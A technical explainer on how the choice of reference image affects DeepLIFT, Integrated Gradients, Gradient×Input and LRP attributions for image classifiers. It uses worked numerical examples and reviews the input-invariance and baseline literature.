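# How the choice of reference image affects DeepLIFT and related attribution methods on colour images

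## How DeepLIFT and related methods use a reference input

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains individual predictions of a neural network. For an image, it gives each pixel a score for how much that pixel raised or lowered the network's output. The user supplies a second input, called the reference, which should represent a neutral or empty case. DeepLIFT then divides the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the reference among the pixels. Later work builds on the version presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017).

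For white handwritten digits on black, an all-black image is a natural reference, and the 2017 DeepLIFT paper uses one. Colour photographs have no such common background. The paper advises users to draw on knowledge of their own field, and lists "how to compute a good reference empirically from the data" as an open question. The choice matters because changing the reference can move credit from some pixels to others even when the image and the network stay the same. Integrated Gradients also needs a reference from the user. Two older methods, Gradient×Input and layer-wise relevance propagation, have a reference of zero built into their formulas, where it is easy to overlook.

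### Classifiers, logits and attribution maps

An image classifier takes an image as a set of numbers and returns a score for each class in a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "fire engine". Each pixel supplies three numbers, the intensities of its red, green and blue channels, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives the network 150,528 inputs. These pass through a series of layers. A unit in a typical layer multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds the products and a learned constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total to produce its activation. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

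The last layer outputs one number per class, the logit. The softmax then normalises the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Attribution methods usually explain the logit instead of the probability. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which first described DeepLIFT, gives the reason with a small example. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$ (the sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1), and the reference sets both inputs to 0. If $x_1$ is 100 and $x_2$ is 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ receives the whole increase of 0.5. If $x_2$ is also 100, the output is still almost exactly 1, so the two inputs split the same increase and the score of $x_1$ drops to 0.25, although it still adds 100 to the logit.

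When scores are computed from logits, a pixel that adds the same amount to every class's logit would get a large score, even though it has no effect on the probabilities. The 2017 paper therefore suggests subtracting the pixel's average contribution to all classes from its contribution to a given class.

The scores for all the inputs, laid out in the shape of the image, form an attribution map. People usually view it as a heatmap, with red where a pixel raised the output and blue where it lowered it. A colour image has three scores per pixel, and the 2016 paper sums them, which preserves the total. The maps can be large. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which applies DeepLIFT to video models for diagnosing depression, produces a little over 600,000 scores per clip, one for each colour channel of each pixel in 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels.

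### Why gradients fail when a unit saturates

The most obvious score for a pixel is the gradient, the partial derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel. It measures how fast the logit would change if the pixel changed very slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel.

The trouble is that an input can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this in the 2017 paper with a tiny network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off once the sum reaches 1. In symbols,

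$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h.$$

When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so the ReLU is off, $h$ is 0 and $y$ is 1. A slight change to either input leaves the ReLU off, so both gradients are zero and a gradient map would show both inputs as irrelevant. But the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0, so the inputs account for all of it. Removing one input at a time also fails to show this, because the remaining input is enough to keep the output at 1.

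Using a reference avoids this problem. If the reference sets both inputs to 0, its output is 0, while the actual input's output is 1. That leaves a difference of 1 to divide between $i_1$ and $i_2$, whatever the slope is at the actual input. DeepLIFT is essentially a method for dividing up such a difference in a network with many layers.

### DeepLIFT step by step

DeepLIFT first runs the network on the image and on the reference, recording every unit's activation each time. A unit with activation $x$ on the image and reference activation $x^0$ has a difference from reference of $\Delta x = x - x^0$. The user chooses only the reference image, which determines the reference activations of all the hidden units.

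Next comes a requirement on the scores. Let $t$ be the logit to explain, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the inputs, and let $C_{x_i t}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to the change in $t$. DeepLIFT demands

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{x_i t} = \Delta t = t - t^0.$$

The scores must add up to the change in the model's output from the reference to the image. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, though it is more commonly known as completeness. Each score therefore measures a pixel's contribution to that change, rather than its effect in absolute terms.

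To compute the contributions, DeepLIFT works with multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the input difference that produced it,

$$m_{x t} = \frac{C_{x t}}{\Delta x},$$

and it plays the role of a gradient over a step of finite size. Two rules supply the multipliers for a single layer.

The Linear rule applies to weighted sums. If $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, then $\Delta z = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$, because the bias $b$ is the same in both passes and cancels. Input $i$ contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$ to $\Delta z$, and its multiplier is the weight $w_i$.

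The Rescale rule covers a nonlinear function $f$ with a single input, such as a ReLU. Because there is only one input, it must receive the entire change in the output, so the multiplier is

$$m_{z h} = \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z} = \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}.$$

This fraction is the slope of the straight line between two points on the curve of $f$, whereas an ordinary gradient is the slope of the curve at one of them. If $z$ is very close to its reference value, the fraction becomes numerically unstable, and the gradient can replace it.

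The chain rule for multipliers then links the layers. With a hidden layer $y_1, \dots, y_k$ between the inputs and $t$,

$$m_{x_i t} = \sum_{j} m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j t}.$$

It has the same form as the chain rule for gradients, which is why a single backward pass is enough. The final score of input $i$ is $\Delta x_i \, m_{x_i t}$. Completeness carries over from layer to layer: if the inputs' contributions to each $y_j$ add up to $\Delta y_j$, and the contributions of the $y_j$ to $t$ add up to $\Delta t$, then

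$$\sum_i \Delta x_i\, m_{x_i t} = \sum_j m_{y_j t} \sum_i m_{x_i y_j} \Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j t}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta t.$$

In the saturated network, let $z = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ be the value that enters the ReLU. At the reference, $z^0 = 1$, $h^0 = 1$ and $y^0 = 0$; at the input, $z = -1$, $h = 0$ and $y = 1$. The Rescale multiplier is $\Delta h / \Delta z = (-1)/(-2) = 1/2$. The Linear multipliers before and after the ReLU are both $-1$, so each input has an overall multiplier of $(-1)(1/2)(-1) = 1/2$. Each input differs from its reference value by 1, so its score is 1/2. The two scores add to 1, as completeness requires.

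These rules handle the max-pooling layers in image classifiers less well. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small window, and that activation may be in a different place for the photograph than for the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues list the treatment of such layers as an open question, and their own digit classifier had no pooling layers. Koenen and Wright (2023) describe the same difficulty in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, and their software lets users treat max-pooling as averaging during the backward pass. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the Rescale version loses completeness when a network multiplies activations by one another, as the gates in some recurrent networks do.

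The Rescale rule can also miss an input's contribution, so the 2017 paper adds an alternative called RevealCancel. Suppose a network computes $\min(a, b)$ as $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, with a reference of zero for both inputs, and let $a = 5$ and $b = 3$. The ReLU receives 2 and returns 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. Input $a$ then gets 5 through the direct route and $-5$ through the ReLU, a total of 0, while $b$ gets all 3 units of output, even though the minimum depends on both numbers. RevealCancel separates the positive part of the change that enters the ReLU (here $+5$, from $a$) from the negative part ($-3$, from $b$). It measures the effect of each part with and without the other part present, and takes the average. The positive part then accounts for 3.5 and the negative part for $-1.5$, so both inputs end up with 1.5, half of the minimum. RevealCancel did better than Rescale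 in the paper's digit experiment. On simulated DNA data, however, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer produced less noise than using RevealCancel throughout, because RevealCancel can give credit to small fluctuations at units that never switch on.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve the saturation problem by another route. Instead of following differences through the layers, they treat the network as one function $F$ and move gradually from the reference $x^0$ to the image $x$ along a straight line. At each point on the line they take the ordinary gradient. The score is the average of those gradients multiplied by the difference between image and reference:

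$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^0 + \alpha (x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image. For a photograph and a black reference, the intermediate inputs are darkened copies of the photograph that get brighter as $\alpha$ increases. In the saturated network, the sum of the inputs is $2\alpha$ along the line, so the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2, so each input scores 1/2, as with DeepLIFT.

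Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness, because integrating the gradients along a path from the reference to the image gives the total change in the model's output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) report in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that this usually takes roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image, compared with one backward pass for DeepLIFT.

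DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is closely related to Integrated Gradients. For a single ReLU, the Rescale multiplier equals the average slope along the segment from $z^0$ to $z$. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) therefore describes DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as Integrated Gradients applied layer by layer. Chaining the layers together only approximates Integrated Gradients for the whole network, because a product of averages generally differs from the average of the products.

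Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider this a real defect in DeepLIFT, because two networks that compute the same function can then receive different scores. Take these two:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks return the same output for every possible input. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of zero, both return 1. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the scores 1.5 and $-0.5$ in the network on the left, but 2 and $-1$ in the network on the right, although the networks differ only in where the constant 1 enters. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and $-0.5$ for both because it depends only on the function the network computes. For the minimum function, though, both Integrated Gradients and Rescale assign the whole score to the smaller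 input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan discuss that case and find it somewhat subjective to prefer an equal split.

Ancona and colleagues compared the methods in practice on several networks, including a classifier for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and Inception V3, a large network for ImageNet photographs. They set random groups of inputs to zero and checked whether the scores in each group added up to the resulting change in output. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients behaved very similarly, except in a recurrent network with multiplied activations. DeepLIFT is therefore usually a good substitute for Integrated Gradients and needs much less computation, but the two may still differ on a particular network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy, recommends treating them as distinct methods outside a restricted set of architectures.

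### The hidden zero in Gradient×Input and LRP

Gradient×Input multiplies each input by its gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial F / \partial x_i$. The user enters no reference, but the formula has one all the same. Approximate the network near the image by a straight line and ask what that line predicts for an input of all zeros:

$$F(0) \approx F(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(0 - x_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(x) - F(0) \approx \sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

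The scores are thus meant to explain the difference between the image and zero. Because they use only the slope at the image, they also have the saturation problem, and both inputs to the saturated network get a score of 0.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the logit itself and hands it back through the layers as "relevance". In the basic rule, unit $i$ receives from unit $j$ above it a share in proportion to its part of the weighted sum:

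$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{b_j + \sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by numbers near zero. The bias $b_j$ contributes to the denominator but is not a pixel, so the relevance assigned to it is lost as relevance is passed back to the input, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes for this family of rules.

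LRP's zero reference is less visible than that of Gradient×Input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which also introduced DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT to many references, describes LRP as DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all units fixed at zero. This is a stronger assumption than using an all-zero reference image, because in a network with biases that image still produces non-zero activations in the hidden layers, and there may be no image for which every unit is at zero. The theory behind LRP expands each layer around a root point, an input for which the function being explained equals zero. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) similarly points out that zero is not a valid root point in general.

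Ancona and colleagues write the score from each of these methods as an input difference times a gradient. The methods differ in what they use for the slope $f'(z)$ at a nonlinearity. The last column of the table below gives the scores of $i_1$ and $i_2$ in the saturated network, with zero as the reference.

| Method | Input difference | Slope at each nonlinearity | Reference | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
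| Gradient×Input | $x_i$ | $f'(z)$ at the image | zero input, implicit | 0 and 0 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | $x_i$ | $f(z)/z$ | zero at every unit, implicit | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | $x_i - x_i^0$ | $f'(z)$, with the whole gradient averaged along the line | chosen by the user | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $x_i - x_i^0$ | $\dfrac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}$ | chosen by the user | 1/2 and 1/2 |

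From this form the exact conditions for agreement follow. For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the gradient. LRP with the ε-rule therefore coincides with Gradient×Input whenever ReLUs are the network's only nonlinearities, with or without biases. (This assumes that ε is negligible and that the bias counts in the denominator, as in the formula above.)

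For LRP and DeepLIFT to agree, the reference must be an input of zeros, the network must have no additive biases, and every nonlinearity must return 0 for 0. ReLU and tanh meet the last condition, but the sigmoid does not. With a sigmoid, $f(z)/z$ can become enormous for small $z$, so a few inputs receive most of the relevance. Together, the two results imply that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule equals Gradient×Input in a network with only ReLUs, no biases and a zero reference.

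The condition on biases is easy to leave out. Koenen and Wright's 2023 description of their software states the equivalence without it, but their 2024 paper, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, gives it in full. An example from the DeepLIFT paper, a single ReLU with a bias of $-10$, shows why the condition matters. At an input of 10.1, the unit returns 0.1. Gradient×Input assigns 10.1 to the input and $-10$ to the bias, and LRP also assigns 10.1 to the input. DeepLIFT with a zero reference assigns the input 0.1, the change in output from the reference. At an input of 9.9, all three methods assign the input 0, so the Gradient×Input and LRP scores fall by about 10 while the output falls by 0.1.

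Hesse and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients from a zero reference also equals Gradient×Input exactly. This is because halving every pixel value in such a network halves every weighted sum, so no ReLU switches on or off, and the gradient stays constant along the line towards zero. The researchers also found that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two application areas they tried. Ordinary image classifiers do have biases, so the choice between the methods still matters for them even when the reference is always zero.

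The colour that an all-zero reference represents depends on preprocessing, because the methods work on the values the network receives. Zeros represent black if preprocessing only rescales intensities to run from 0 to 1, but if it subtracts the average colour of the training photographs, as is common, they represent that average, typically a dull grey or brown. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 experiment on small colour photographs used a reference of all zeros after preprocessing. Anyone who runs Gradient×Input or LRP on a colour image implicitly uses the same reference.

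## Why a different reference gives different scores

A DeepLIFT score is the difference between an input's value in the image and its value in the reference, times a multiplier. The scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the reference. The input differences, the multipliers and this total all depend on the reference, so changing the reference can change the scores through each of them.

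The reference affects scores most directly through the input difference. If a pixel has the same value as the reference, its difference is zero and so is its score, however strongly the network relies on that value. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of image networks in geoscience, calls this the "ignorant to zero input" issue and finds it in Gradient×Input and in Integrated Gradients with a blank reference. Ancona and colleagues point out that the reference has to be a possible input, so black can mean either missing information or a pixel that really is black.

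The multipliers change with the reference because they depend on the slope between each unit's reference activation and its actual activation. A pixel's score can therefore change even if its own reference value stays the same, because other pixels feed the same unit.

The sum of the scores changes only if the differences or the multipliers change. It is still worth checking separately because it sets the scale of the whole map and sometimes its sign.

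### One red pixel and five references

Take a unit that responds to red. It receives the three channels of one pixel, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2R - G - B - 0.5).$$

For the slightly orange red $(1, 0.2, 0)$, the ReLU receives 1.3 and returns 1.3. With a black reference it receives $-0.5$ and returns 0. The Rescale multiplier of the ReLU is therefore $1.3/1.8 \approx 0.72$. Red differs from its reference value by 1 and has a weight of 2, so it scores $1 \times 2 \times 0.72 = 1.44$. Green scores $0.2 \times (-1) \times 0.72 = -0.14$, and blue, which is 0 in both images, scores 0. The same calculation for other references gives:

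| Reference | $(R, G, B)$ | Output for reference | ReLU multiplier | Score of R | Score of G | Score of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.72 | 1.44 | −0.14 | 0 | 1.3 |
| White | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| Mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| Blue | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.93 | −0.09 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

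Black, white and mid-grey references give different scores only because they change the input differences. The weights 2, −1 and −1 add up to zero, so every shade of grey puts the ReLU at $-0.5$ and leaves its multiplier at 0.72. Switching from black to white takes the red channel from all of the positive credit to none. Green changes sign because the pixel has more green than black and less than white. With a black reference, the unit responds because the pixel contains red, whereas with a white one, which has just as much red as the pixel, it responds because the pixel lacks green and blue. Both are correct accounts of how the unit gets to 1.3.

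Comparing the blue reference with the black one isolates the effect of the multiplier. Both have the same red and green values, so the input differences in those channels are unchanged, and the total is still 1.3. But the blue reference puts the ReLU's input further below its threshold, at $-1.5$, which lowers the multiplier to 0.46, so red's score drops from 1.44 to 0.93.

The red reference changes the total of the scores. Pure red activates the unit 0.2 more than the actual pixel does, and the method attributes this entire shortfall to the pixel's trace of green. A user who saw only these scores might conclude that nothing in the pixel is evidence for red.

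Scores still depend on the reference under the RevealCancel rule. The rule gives red 1.4 and green −0.1 with a black reference, and the same scores as Rescale with a white one.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends checking that the network's output for the reference is near zero, so that users can read the scores as shares of the output itself. Here the check rules out the red reference but does not distinguish among the other four. About 74% of all colours in the RGB cube give this unit an output of exactly 0. The paper also does not treat the check as sufficient. Its example is a photograph of, say, a microscope, altered by a tiny, carefully designed perturbation that brings the score for "elephant" to zero. Attributions computed with that reference could contain artefacts of it.

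### How credit moves to a neighbouring pixel

A heatmap that sums the three channels would hide most of the changes in the table, because four of the five references give the pixel the same total of 1.3. Changing the reference can also move credit from one pixel to another, and the heatmap would still show that.

Consider a simple edge detector on two neighbouring grey pixels,

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_1 - p_2 - 0.2),$$

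with a white pixel $p_1 = 1$ beside a black pixel $p_2 = 0$. The output is 0.8. Any uniform reference puts the ReLU at $-0.2$ and gives an output of 0, so the multiplier is $0.8/1 = 0.8$ each time. With a black reference only $p_1$ differs, and it gets all 0.8. With a white reference only $p_2$ differs, so all 0.8 goes to the black pixel. Mid-grey gives each of them 0.4. The unit detects a contrast, which belongs to neither pixel alone, and the reference decides which side of the edge lights up in the map.

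If the reference varies across the image, a pixel's score can also change because of the reference values at other pixels. With a reference that is black at $p_1$ and white at $p_2$, the ReLU's reference input is $-1.2$, its multiplier is 0.4, and each pixel scores 0.4. The score for $p_1$ is half what it was with the all-black reference, although neither its value nor its own reference value has changed. Any non-uniform reference, such as a blurred copy or another photograph, can have this effect.

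*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) states that, with a constant reference, features far from the reference value may get too much credit and features close to it too little, even when the close ones make up the object of interest.

Ancona and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on images of handwritten digits, encoded with $-1$ for the background and 1 for the strokes. A reference of zero is therefore mid-grey instead of black. With this reference, the method gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of a 0. A black reference would have given each of those pixels a score of exactly zero. The high scores make some sense, since the lack of strokes in the middle is a good clue that the digit is a 0, and the method can't find that clue with a black reference.

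Koenen and Wright measured how far an input's importance can depend on the reference, using simulated data rather than images. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples in which the outcome was the sum of four separate effects plus noise. One input had an average value of 2 and added its own value to the outcome. Its contribution averaged 2 when the reference was zero, but centred on zero when the reference was the average of each input, so typical values of that input received almost no credit. Koenen and Wright conclude that researchers answer a different question with each reference, and that an input with a large score under one may be irrelevant under another.

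### Integrated Gradients depends on the reference too

For a single unit, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the same scores as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule in both examples. As the input moves along the straight line from the reference, the value entering the unit changes at a constant rate, so the average slope equals the Rescale multiplier. For the red pixel and the black reference, the ReLU is off for the first 28% of the path and on for the remaining 72%, which gives the factor of 0.72. Switching from DeepLIFT to Integrated Gradients would therefore not settle whether to use a black or a white reference.

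In deeper networks, the value that enters a later unit need not move in a straight line. The Rescale rule uses only its two end points, whereas Integrated Gradients depends on everything in between. One of the two equivalent networks discussed earlier shows what this can hide:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{at} \quad x_1 = 3,\; x_2 = 1.$$

With a reference of zero, the input to the outer ReLU is 0 at the start of the path and 1 at the end, so the ReLU's Rescale multiplier is 1. In between, that input falls to $-1/3$ and becomes positive only halfway along the path. The average gradient is therefore half its final value, so Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and $-0.5$ where DeepLIFT gives 2 and $-1$.

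The size of this disagreement depends on the reference. If the reference is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the input to the outer ReLU rises steadily from 0 to 1, and both methods give 2 and $-1$. They also give 2 and $-1$ for the other network, so DeepLIFT no longer scores the two implementations differently. The output for this reference is 0, as it is for the reference of zero. Comparing DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients under one reference therefore gives little information about how closely they would agree under another.

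### Two networks with identical outputs and different maps

The scores can change even when nobody deliberately changes the reference, because changing how the images are encoded can change what the reference means. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from $-1$ to 0.

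The second network needed no training. If $m$ is the constant image added to every input, each first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b_1$ gets the new bias

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w^{\top}(x + m) + b_2 = w^{\top}x + b_1.$$

The first layer produces the same activations as before and the later layers are unchanged, so both networks return the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%. Their gradients are also identical. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attribution maps should then be identical too. They call this requirement input invariance, meaning that an attribution method should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does.

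Plain gradient maps passed the test. Gradient×Input failed because it multiplies the same gradients by different pixel values. Integrated Gradients failed with a reference of zero but passed with a black reference, an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. That value moved from 0 to $-1$ with the data, so the differences between image and reference stayed the same.

The same failure occurs in the two-pixel edge detector. After the shift, the white pixel has the value 0 and the black one $-1$. The bias stays at $-0.2$ because the weights 1 and $-1$ cancel, and the output is still 0.8. A reference of zero now represents white instead of black, so the whole 0.8 is attributed to the black pixel instead of the white one. With a reference of $-1$, it is attributed to the white pixel again.

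Kindermans and colleagues went on to add patterns instead of a uniform value. One was a checkerboard. Another was a hand-drawn cat, which they worked into a shift designed for one particular digit $x$. For a desired map $\hat{s}$, they computed, pixel by pixel,

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f_1(x)/\partial x} - x,$$

and limited the result to between $-0.3$ and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. Without that limit, multiplying the gradient by the shifted image $x + m$ would return exactly $\hat{s}$. A cat duly appeared in the explanation of a digit, although the network's output had not changed. The black reference failed here as well, because a single lowest value cannot follow a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

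| Method and reference | Same value subtracted everywhere | Checkerboard or cat added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | map changes | map changes |
| LRP (zero root point) | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, lowest pixel value | same map | map changes |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

PatternAttribution was the only method in the table that passed in every case. It is related to LRP and estimates its root points from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output across the data, which does not change when a constant is added. SmoothGrad averages another method's maps over many noisy copies of the image, and it got the same result as that method each time.

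Kindermans and colleagues also mention a repair but did not test it. If a user normalises the data to cancel the exact shift before computing the scores, many of the methods pass again. The researchers consider this far from a systematic solution, because it requires knowing the shift and would not cover every other transformation.

### Whether the reference should have shifted too

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the experiment "lacks fairness" because the black reference adapts to the shift in the images and the zero reference does not. Tan repeated the test with a uniform shift of 0.5, moved the zero reference by the same amount, and recovered the original map.

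The formal principle behind this is what Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call affine scale invariance. It requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, provided that the input, the reference and the model all change together. Their example is temperature, where the scores should be the same whether the model receives Celsius or Fahrenheit. Zero degrees is a different temperature on the two scales, so a reference of 0°C has to become 32°F rather than stay at zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves the property for a family of methods that includes the Aumann–Shapley method from economics, on which Integrated Gradients is based. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses it as one of the axioms that distinguish Integrated Gradients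 from related methods.

Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but the answer follows from its rules. If the reference becomes $x^0 + m$, the input differences are the same as before:

$$(x + m) - (x^0 + m) = x - x^0.$$

The new biases also restore every unit's activation for both the image and the reference, so all the multipliers and the total stay the same. DeepLIFT therefore passes the test for any constant shift, including the checkerboard and the cat, as long as the reference shifts too. If the reference is fixed at zero, it may fail. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* later found that Deep SHAP, the version of DeepLIFT with many references, passed a shift test, as expected if its references come from the shifted data.

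One of Tan's results seems to contradict the principle. After a cross-shaped shift, moving the zero reference by the same cross did not restore the map. Tan attributes this to a distorted curve of the model's uncertainty across different reference values. But in that part of the paper, Tan searches only reference images with one uniform value. The shifted counterpart of such an image contains a cross, so it would not appear on the curve. The algebra holds for each pixel separately, so it also applies to a cross-shaped shift. Most likely, the biases in this test did not cancel the shift exactly. The biases in a convolutional layer could not do so, since each filter uses the same bias at every position in the image.

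The objection is therefore right about DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Their maps changed because the image was compared with white instead of black, so "incorrect" is too strong a word for them. The objection does not defend Gradient×Input or LRP, which have no reference for the user to change. It also doesn't settle which reference to use, because the two networks compute the same thing in different units, and either black or white can be the reference in both.

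The uniform shift is also common with colour photographs. Subtracting the average colour of the training images adds a constant to each channel, and the biases of a convolutional layer can compensate for this everywhere except near borders padded with zeros. Two networks, one with this preprocessing step and one without, could therefore classify the same photographs identically but produce different maps from a reference of all zeros. To use the same reference in both networks, a user has to choose it as an actual colour and preprocess it in the same way as the photograph.

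## Using one fixed neutral image

Since the reference has to be an actual colour, the simplest policy is to use one colour for every photograph. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021), which describes a collection of attribution methods for the neural-network software PyTorch, lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common references for image classification.

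Using one fixed neutral image has several advantages. Anyone who knows the colour can rebuild the reference exactly, because it doesn't depend on a blur width or a random sample. DeepLIFT needs to run the network on it only once and can reuse the stored activations for every later image. The reference also contains nothing from the photograph that the user wants to explain.

A fixed reference makes the totals of different maps comparable as well. By completeness, the scores $\phi_i(x)$ for an image $x$ add up to $F(x) - F(x^0)$. If a second image $y$ has the same reference, the term $F(x^0)$ cancels:

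$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) - \sum_i \phi_i(y) = F(x) - F(y).$$

Suppose the network gives one photograph of a fire engine a logit of 14 and another a logit of 10. With the same reference for both, the scores in the first photograph's attribution map add up to 4 more than those in the second's. If each photograph had its own reference, such as a blurred copy of itself, the difference might not be 4, because the network's outputs for the two references could also differ.

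### A near-zero output and an absence of signal

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies using a reference by how people assign blame. When people say that something caused an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, and the reference represents that absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan therefore want a reference with near-zero output to also convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the features visible in the map come only from the photograph being explained. The altered microscope photograph has a near-zero output for "elephant" but still contains a lot of signal.

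In their view, a black image meets both conditions. It shows no objects, people intuitively see it as empty, and it is a valid input for an image classifier, unlike the all-zero vector they use for text. Random noise shows no objects either, but they suggest that black may display edges more cleanly. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) objects that black and uniform noise are both outliers for most pretrained networks, so explanations relative to either may have little relevance.

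It is easy to check whether the reference image gives a near-zero output, but the check works only on probabilities. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define the network's output as a number between 0 and 1. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit near zero does not show that the network is neutral. Someone who explains logits can still run the check on the softmax probabilities.

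An image can also pass the check for some classes and fail it for others. The probabilities add up to 1, so with CIFAR-10's ten classes, at least one class must get 0.1 or more for any reference. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this minimum is only 0.001, but some networks give a blank image a high probability for one class, which makes it a poor reference for explaining that class.

### Why black works for handwritten digits

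Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, their answer is the background. Black pixels in these images have no ink, so an all-black reference is the same picture with every stroke erased. The differences between the input and the reference are zero across the background and large on the strokes.

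Setting pixels to black also deletes part of a digit. Shrikumar and colleagues tested their scores by turning one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They ranked the pixels by how much more each one supported the original digit than the target, erased up to 157 of them (20% of the image), and measured how far the network's output moved towards the target. They used 1,000 test images for each conversion. Erasing the left side of an 8 leaves something like a 3 on a black background, which still resembles the training data. The reference, the background and the erased pixels are all black, so the scores and the test both represent a missing stroke as black pixels.

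In images of digits, black is a sensible way to represent a missing feature because it means "no ink", although it gives no credit to the empty middle of a 0, which Ancona and colleagues found to be a useful clue. No colour has that meaning in a colour photograph. A black pixel may belong to a shadow, a night sky or an animal's fur, and painting a bird black leaves a black bird in the scene instead of removing it.

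### Objects that share the reference's colour

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) demonstrate the problem on ImageNet photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They used Inception V4, which ranks the correct class first for over 80% of the validation images. The network correctly identified a killer whale with high confidence. Integrated Gradients, computed at 500 points along the path from a black reference, did not highlight the black parts of the whale because they match the reference.

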